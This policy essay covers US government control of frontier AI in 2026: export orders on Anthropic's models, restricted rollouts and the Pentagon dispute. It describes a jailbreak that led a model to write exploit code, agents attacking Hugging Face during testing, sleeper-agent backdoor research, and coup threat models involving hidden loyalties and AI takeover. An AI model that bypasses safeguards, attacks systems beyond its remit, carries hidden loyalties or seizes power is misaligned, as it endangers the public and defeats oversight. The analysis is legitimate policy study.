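The American framework contains no known rule on what models may say. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could privately demand that a company follow one as a condition of release, and cites the administration's order against "woke AI". There is no evidence that this has happened. A company willing to reveal such a demand and sue could bring a serious challenge under the First Amendment.

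### The licensing debate since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should issue licences for AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke them. The same year, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and was infeasible because an agency would have to police ever more developers. They made similar points in *AI as Normal Technology* two years later.

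The objection about feasibility has turned out to be half right. In 2026 so few companies could build the most capable models that the US government could delay releases with powers it already had. But its framework exempts open models, and American officials could test GLM-5.2 only when everyone else could. As long as the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, a review can provide a few months' delay at most, which is useful if people use the time to repair their software.

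Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about concentration has held up better, although they were thinking mainly of companies, and the NSA has gained as well. In 2023 Altman proposed a new agency, which Congress would have had to create and which would have had to publish its rules. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in remarks that Just Security quotes, that OpenAI still wants compulsory evaluations because no single company should decide alone what is safe.

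Requiring a licence to release a model does not address the harm it can do before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had done the same kind of thing three times (Fortune, 2026). To prevent such attacks, a government would have to regulate what developers do inside their own laboratories. If government inspectors enforced those rules, they might see models months before the present 30-day review begins.

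## Government orders on who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new AI models from all foreigners, and asked OpenAI to release a new model only to customers that officials had approved. Both actions came less than a month after Executive Order 14409, in which the government promised not to create a licence for AI models.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

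Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers (smaller AI systems) to block requests that resemble a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it began in April to help companies and agencies repair weaknesses in their own software.

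On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS News reported. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

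The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Other developers now have a reason to collect proof of nationality in case they receive a similar order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which of their foreign staff and contractors could access the models, including through other software.

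The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Some accounts differ on the dates. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the shutdown on 13 June, and Quartz (2026) described Fable 5 as still restricted later in July. Anthropic's own notices, which are better evidence, date the shutdown to 12 June and Fable 5's return to 1 July.

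### What the Amazon researchers found

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order kept people from doing with Fable 5 what they could easily do with another model.

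Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. The company said in its statement that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre called the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical case of its own, but officials cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse such systems, according to DW. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

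The government has a better argument than the one based on the Amazon report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly. The company concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A minor jailbreak three days after release could reasonably worry an official who expected a serious one to follow.

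It is harder to explain why officials left OpenAI alone. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the new version scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. This small gap doesn't show which model was more dangerous, and the test doesn't measure safeguards. But if officials were applying a general standard, nobody outside the government could tell what it was.

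Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score each one on four things:

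- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first two criteria of that scale. Developers and officials had no agreed scale in June, so they had no common way to decide whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model.

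### "Is informed" letters

The government has published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued the order. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call the result an "is informed" letter, and it normally works like this:

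1. Officials decide that certain exports are dangerous, such as sales of chipmaking equipment to a particular Chinese factory.
2. They write to the exporter that those exports now require a licence. They don't publish the letter.
3. The exporter must stop at once, but may apply for a licence.
4. The department often follows with a public rule that binds every exporter.

Nvidia received such a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, and the general restrictions on sales to China followed six weeks later. The reported worry about military intelligence suggests another possible basis for the Anthropic order, since Commerce's regulations let it send similar letters about exports to military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and a few other countries.

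The order to Anthropic was much broader than the usual letter, which concerns particular buyers or destinations. It applied to foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. This included those living in the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export" to their home country. The regulations normally exempt permanent residents, but it is unclear whether this order did. The models had faced no export controls before 12 June. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

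Anthropic could have argued that a foreigner who types questions to a model on an American server is not receiving an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that there is some doubt about whether current law covers remote use. The government could have replied that the law also covers some services that Americans provide to dangerous users, even if nothing crosses a border.

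A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence or appeal, but officials in the same department decide both. The 2018 Act bars most ordinary lawsuits, so a company that doesn't bring a constitutional claim has to argue that officials clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Such claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court heard one brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a Commerce Department blacklist, and refused to suspend the listing. Anthropic might also have made a free-speech claim like Daniel Bernstein's, though the claim would be weaker for a commercial service than for a scientist publishing source code. Users who lost access to information would have a stronger claim.

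Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of going to court. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but a full ruling would almost certainly have come after the government had lifted the controls. Even a company that couldn't challenge the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rule of November 2026 in court could read it and object, which a private letter doesn't allow.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

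While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

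Two days later OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version, Sol, had found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one, so the company had rated it below its "Cyber Critical" danger level. OpenAI agreed to the limits but objected to government control of access as a long-term practice. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's complaint that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

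The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

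The White House repeated that denial the following week, when CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were taking over the job of choosing early users. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the members of their own programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One unnamed source said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. The article also carried a report that the White House was using its GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse to decide which companies could have new models.

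The denial may be literally true, since no law required OpenAI to ask and no official is known to have signed a permit. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of the preview, in which customers needed government clearance. For a company that was not on the list, the effect was the same whether officials had refused permission or given OpenAI negative feedback. CNBC's report of a permanent system relies on anonymous sources, so the evidence for that system is weaker than for what happened to GPT-5.6.

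The unpublished August framework did not settle how companies become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that in September businesses badly wanted that status, but nobody outside the administration understood how to get it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some smaller companies attended the preview, according to Fortune.

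As of early December 2026, no second order like the one to Anthropic seems to have become public. One can't be ruled out, because these letters are private and the public learned of the June order from the company that received it. Officials may also not have needed another if developers were already clearing their releases in advance.

### Why companies comply with requests

A request can work nearly as well as an order if the company believes that an order may follow. Let D be the cost of complying, L the cost of an order, and q the chance that refusing leads to one. Looking only at its own costs, a company should comply if

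q × L > D

GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, and the order kept Fable 5 offline for 19. If only the number of days mattered, OpenAI should have complied only if it put the chance of an order above 13/19, or about 68%. The actual threshold was probably much lower, because the order against Anthropic had no known end date when OpenAI decided, and because an order cuts off customers who already rely on a model, while a delayed launch only makes customers wait.

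The government has several ways to discourage an AI company from challenging its orders in court. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit. Officials can also withhold contracts. According to Chatham House, a directive of 5 June told agencies to stop buying from AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic was already in court because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk. It had also recently filed for a share sale, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government able to turn off the company's models. A company in that position might not want a second lawsuit even if it expected to win.

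Unpublished criteria raise q, or at least a company's estimate of it. A developer could check its model against a published rule and go ahead. Without one, it can find out whether officials will object only by asking them. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. This uncertainty makes companies cautious. Unpublished criteria also let officials treat two similar models differently without contradicting anything they have published.

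*Locked Down*, by the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, attributes the shift of control towards intelligence agencies to hurried decisions by companies and officials rather than to malice. That seems plausible for June, when the government was reacting to a warning it had received the same day. But officials who discover that they can hold back a release with a phone call may have little interest in writing rules that limit when they can do so.

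### Who lost access, and for how long

| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public, in every country | Fable 5 | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| More than 100 approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | 14 days, from 12 to 26 June |
| Foreign partners of Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 | From 12 June until some time in July or later |
| OpenAI customers outside the approved list | GPT-5.6 | Up to 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |

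American users lost little in the end. The approved companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else, so a bank in that group could use it to look for weaknesses in its systems while its foreign competitors could not.

European governments had more reason to complain. Chatham House says Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. Axios reported that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman still hoped for access and said the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A United Arab Emirates official told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed. Leicht, also quoted in Axios, expected some foreign users to keep Chinese models as a back-up, since they could run the open ones without depending on the US or Chinese government.

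The order also cut off people whose work made the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the order its British staff could no longer use the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outside evaluators will need more access to find jailbreaks as models become more sophisticated. Export controls based on nationality restrict that access, because many of the best evaluators are not American.

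### A veto, and what came with it

The order gave the government only a veto, not the models' weights or any customer data. The state's share of the most advanced hacking capability may have risen for two weeks, if any agency kept its access while companies lost theirs. It is unclear whether any did, because Anthropic said it had suspended access for all users.

The settlement gave the state more access to Anthropic's technology and resources. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It also promised to send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the controls were lifted after an agreement to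 improve safeguards and expand cooperation.

The order does not fully explain those promises. Anthropic says it had tested models with the government for nearly two years and worked closely with officials in the ten weeks before the settlement. Some of the commitments restate that work, and the company might have offered the rest anyway to win goodwill before its share sale. Still, it made the new promises after the government had shown it could take a product off the market in an afternoon. The staff and computing power add to what the state can do, and any increase in access probably does too.

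An earlier episode gives more direct evidence that the government wanted to protect its own use. In the spring, Anthropic had given the first version of Mythos to about 50 organisations and planned to add roughly 70 more. Officials opposed this, mainly citing security. But Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that one source told The Wall Street Journal the extra users would take up computing power and could make it harder for the government to use the model. If the source is right, officials were using a safety restriction partly to protect their own access.

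### Speed and fair procedure

The argument for acting fast is that some mistakes in cybersecurity are irreversible. If a hostile intelligence service had used an unrestricted model for one weekend, it could have kept every vulnerability it found, even if officials had withdrawn the model on Monday. Withdrawing the model by mistake costs time and money, but the company can turn it back on. Amazon's warning was also credible, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and had much to lose from a shutdown. An official who received the warning on a Friday could not have waited for a public hearing.

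Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. It objected to the procedure, which it thought should rest on a statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one. That is probably true of current technology, and it is a strong argument against that standard, but a weaker one against a temporary shutdown while officials examine the evidence.

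*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute in New York, notes that the Commerce Department acted before the classified tests existed, although the executive order gave it only a consultative part in designing them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was supposed to help run the tests, had lost a third of its staff under the same administration. The institute wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is responsible. A government short of experts is more likely to rely on whichever company contacts it first, and Amazon both sells its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic.

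Restricting one company's model also delays access to similar capabilities only for a limited time. On 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5 appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance, according to CNBC, though that doesn't prove it was as good at hacking. By then Sacks, who had attacked Anthropic's release in June, was warning that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) had quoted him making a similar complaint in June, when he defended the president's earlier strategy of favouring innovation.

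The June order also took the models away from many of the defenders who could have used the delay to repair their software, which made the delay less useful. The danger of a serious jailbreak could justify a shutdown over the first weekend on the evidence of a phone call and a short report. By the following week, officials had the report, the company's engineers and a federal testing centre to consult, and they could have either published a reason for keeping the models offline or restored public access to Fable 5.

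## What a government gains from privileged access to advanced AI

A government has privileged access to an AI model if it can use the model before others can, or use a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. American security agencies have had both kinds of access. How much power this gives them depends on what the models can do and whose work they could replace.

### Finding software flaws first

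An intelligence agency can use a software flaw to break into computers until someone fixes it. The NSA kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool to exploit it. Unknown hackers published the tool in 2017, and North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

AI now finds software flaws cheaply. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Models have improved since. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, when the model was not available to the public.

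The ability is well demonstrated, but the advantage it gives a government is harder to measure. Suppose an agency finds r usable flaws a week, and each one lasts m weeks before someone else finds and repairs it. At any time the agency has a stock of about

r × m

If an agency that hacks other countries uses an AI model to find 10 new software flaws a week, and each flaw stays usable for 20 weeks, it has 200 usable flaws at any time. If defenders get the same model and repair flaws within three weeks, that stock falls to 30, even though the agency's own model is as good as before. The agency therefore has a reason to want the model released slowly, but it also has a reason to want a fast release, because its own government's computers contain many of the same flaws.

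### Reading records that nobody had time to read

Police states have usually collected more than they could read. The East German Stasi employed about 91,000 people full-time in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million, and it still relied on informants to tell it where to look. Suppose an agency has a file of 5,000 words on each of 100 million people. An analyst who reads 24 files a day reads about 6,000 a year, so reading them all in a year would take nearly 17,000 analysts. A model that reads a million words for a dollar could read them all for $500,000.

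Models can already infer private facts from such material. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked them to guess facts such as the writer's home town and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Linking a whole country's records accurately is harder, because people share names and old addresses stay in databases for years. Nobody has publicly shown that it can be done. An error rate of 1% would put false information in a million of those 100 million files.

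### Doing without people who might refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but other commanders obeyed.

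AI has begun to replace some of this work. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese police forces that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers. Some Ukrainian drones can complete an attack after jamming cuts off the operator. But no government has an army or a tax office that runs without people. This third gain is mostly a forecast, although it would change a ruler's position far more than the other two.

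### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of Defense had a special version called Claude Gov and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

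In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated this. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people on its own.

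On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

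Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. One of the two laws he used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" on a new draft of the contract.

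The government's main argument was that a company should not decide how the military operates. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles are used in. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department phone for permission when it needed an exception, which would work badly during an attack. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a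 supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

However, an agency's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, and they do much of this in secret. If elected officials should set the limits, Congress has at least as good a claim as the defence secretary, and it has passed no general law on using AI to search Americans' records in bulk. The department could also have bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

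### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump made much of the department's position a policy for all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to give their staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". They had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The memorandum also orders:

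- a plan for high-security AI computing centres
- shared exchanges of data and models among the agencies
- special hiring and pay rules, and a reserve of outside experts whom the government can call on

Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which their staff depend. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year. It is unclear whether Claude Gov would have failed the first requirement. Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor switch it off, so its two restrictions existed only in the contract. But officials could argue that a contract that forbids a use also blocks it.

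The memorandum forbids the agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, part of it is classified, and it cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance had banned uses such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The Constitution still protects those people, but a junior official can more easily cite an explicit ban when refusing an order. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

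### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also blocked the order to all agencies and the order to contractors, but said the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

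On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

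On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Anthropic remains shut out of the defence contracts that the second law covers.

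### Companies as a check on the state

The dispute shows that one company can publicize a government's demands but probably can't stop the government from getting what it wants. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. As of September, the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

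If n suppliers can do a job and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is

pⁿ

If four suppliers decide independently and each is as likely to refuse as to agree, the chance that all four refuse is 1 in 16. The true chance is probably lower, because each supplier can see what happened to the first one that refused. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

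Without Anthropic's refusal, there would have been no court ruling on whether the government may blacklist an AI company for its views, and the public would know much less about what the department wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs on Anthropic's side. The company also kept some bargaining power. The government continued to discuss Mythos with the company even while telling judges that Anthropic could not be trusted.

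### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

The most detailed case for worrying about the loss of human refusal is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Tom Davidson, whom Filan (2025) interviewed in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, works at the research group Forethought. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs many people to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials.
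2. Advanced AI could do those people's work, so their refusal would matter less.
3. A leader could openly make the AI systems loyal to himself, for example by ordering that military robots obey only him.
4. Alternatively, a few insiders could build in a secret loyalty during training. AI systems that help design their successors could then pass it on.
5. A small group might also get exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and run huge numbers of copies at once.
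6. Any of these three advantages could let a small group stage a coup, or dismantle the checks on an office it already holds.

The group could be a president's or general's staff, or equally the executives of an AI company. The argument is therefore a case against giving either the state or a company sole access to the best systems, and it gives no general reason to prefer companies to the state.

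The first step has good historical support, but the evidence for the others is uneven. On secret loyalties, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in 2024 to write safe code normally but insert flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. The result shows that developers can hide a simple trigger in a model, but not that they can give it a lasting loyalty to a person. The fifth step assumes systems far more capable than those of 2025, when the paper appeared, and a lead over everyone else that lasts long enough to use.

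One objection is that coups in rich democracies are very rare. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. This is reassuring only if the causes of that stability remain. If rich democracies survive partly because soldiers and civil servants won't follow a usurper, their record is weak evidence about a country that no longer needs them.

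Rivals may also catch up too fast for exclusive access to matter. A Chinese company largely matched Fable 5's general performance in 38 days. That is a good reason to doubt that exclusive access would help a plot that takes years, but a weaker one for a quick plot, since many coups are over within a few days.

Another objection is that a system able to take over a country might not obey the person who ordered the takeover. One commenter discussing *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a coup leader would have to trust the AI and could hardly use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. If so, the risk of an AI takeover would add to the risk of a human coup.

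AI could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders, because developers can train every copy to refuse, whereas an army always contains some officers who will obey. In the dispute over Claude, the appeals court's majority sees a danger in a military AI that might stop in the middle of an operation. But citizens would want it to stop if the operation were a coup. Commanders need to know in advance which orders the system will refuse, and the public needs to know that it will refuse orders to help seize power.

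### The case that companies are the greater danger

The opposite worry is that the state is too weak, and the facts about AI capacity support it better than most warnings about government power admit:

| | Companies | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Most of it | A small share, mainly in national laboratories |
| Frontier models | All the leading American ones | None that outsiders know of; it uses the companies' models |
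| Skilled people | Most new specialists | Relatively few |
| Data | What customers type, buy and watch | Tax, benefit, border and court records, and whatever it buys |
| Power to compel | Can refuse to sell or cut off a customer | Can requisition, ban, prosecute and imprison |

Stanford University's AI Index found that 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into universities, which left few for government. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about 30 times as much in 2025, roughly $400 billion, mostly in data centres. Memorandum 11 refers to a "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can, and to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

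A government's dependence on private suppliers is a weakness. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite network near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not he decided wisely, he was a private citizen whom Ukrainian voters could not remove. The agencies that ordered a halt to the use of Claude still needed months to replace it. If the only supplier of a much better model had refused in the same way, the government might have had to give in.

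A weak state also can't protect people from criminals or powerful companies. Officials who can't use a frontier model will struggle to secure government computers before criminals attack them. Private companies have also done worse things with their power than any AI company has. By 1803 the East India Company had an army about twice the size of Britain's and ruled much of India for its shareholders. Parliament restrained the company by increasing the British state's control over it, though for most Indians this replaced one foreign ruler with another.

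This case is convincing about ownership and expertise, and it justifies giving the government good models, more engineers and several suppliers. It is less convincing about the power to compel, because the state has far more of it. No AI company can imprison a critic, and in June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best products off the market with a letter. People on both sides would worry about a government with police and prisons that also controls the best models and no longer needs many people to use them.

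### Public stakes in AI companies

Some proposals would give the public a share of private AI wealth without a government takeover. In a 2021 essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman suggested that large companies hand over new shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a national fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult. If the fund kept all the shares, its stake after n years would be

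1 − 1.025⁻ⁿ

That comes to about 22% after ten years, enough to influence most companies. If the fund passed the shares and their votes on to citizens, no official would control them.

The US government has already become a shareholder in other strategic companies. In June 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which carries few financial rights but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It gets no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

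A passive stake in an AI company gives the state money but no access to the models, though it also gives the state a reason to regulate the company leniently. A golden share could give the president a say over who may use a model and for what. With a golden share in Anthropic, a president might have removed the company's two restrictions in private, without a blacklisting for a judge to review.

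## Safeguards that have held and safeguards that have failed

The public learned what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic because the company refused and then sued. People whose phone records or fingerprints a government holds can seldom refuse, so they depend on courts, legislatures, watchdogs and the design of the system for protection.

A safeguard works if it stops, narrows or exposes a use that officials wanted, and if the effect lasts. A ban on something nobody wanted to do may be a good law, but it is untested. A court order that officials get around within a year has only delayed them. Exposure is the weakest kind of success because officials can carry on, though stopping or narrowing a use often begins with exposing it.

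### Court rulings in Germany, Jamaica and Kenya

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. The Census Act let local authorities use people's answers to correct their registers of residents, and let other public bodies have some of the individual data. Many people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court about how much data would be collected and the possibility of comparing it with other registers, according to the blog Data protection for everyone (2023). The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start.

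In its ruling on the 1983 Census Act, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the German Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide in principle who may have their personal data and for what use. The state may limit this right only for an overriding public interest and under a clear statute. The court upheld the census questions but required stronger procedural safeguards. According to the court's summary, *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*, it struck down the transfers of census data to registers and other authorities but allowed transfers for research.

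The census finally took place in 1987. The government could use the data for statistics but not for the other purposes it had planned, which is a strong form of purpose limitation. The Czech Constitutional Court referred to the ruling in 2011 when it annulled the country's data retention law, according to BvD (2023), a German association of data protection officers. The EU's top court annulled the directive behind such laws three years later. In Germany, purpose limitation has weakened somewhat. A 2021 law lets dozens of public registers use the tax number as a common identifier, which makes their records easier to link. The federal data protection commissioner objected at the time.

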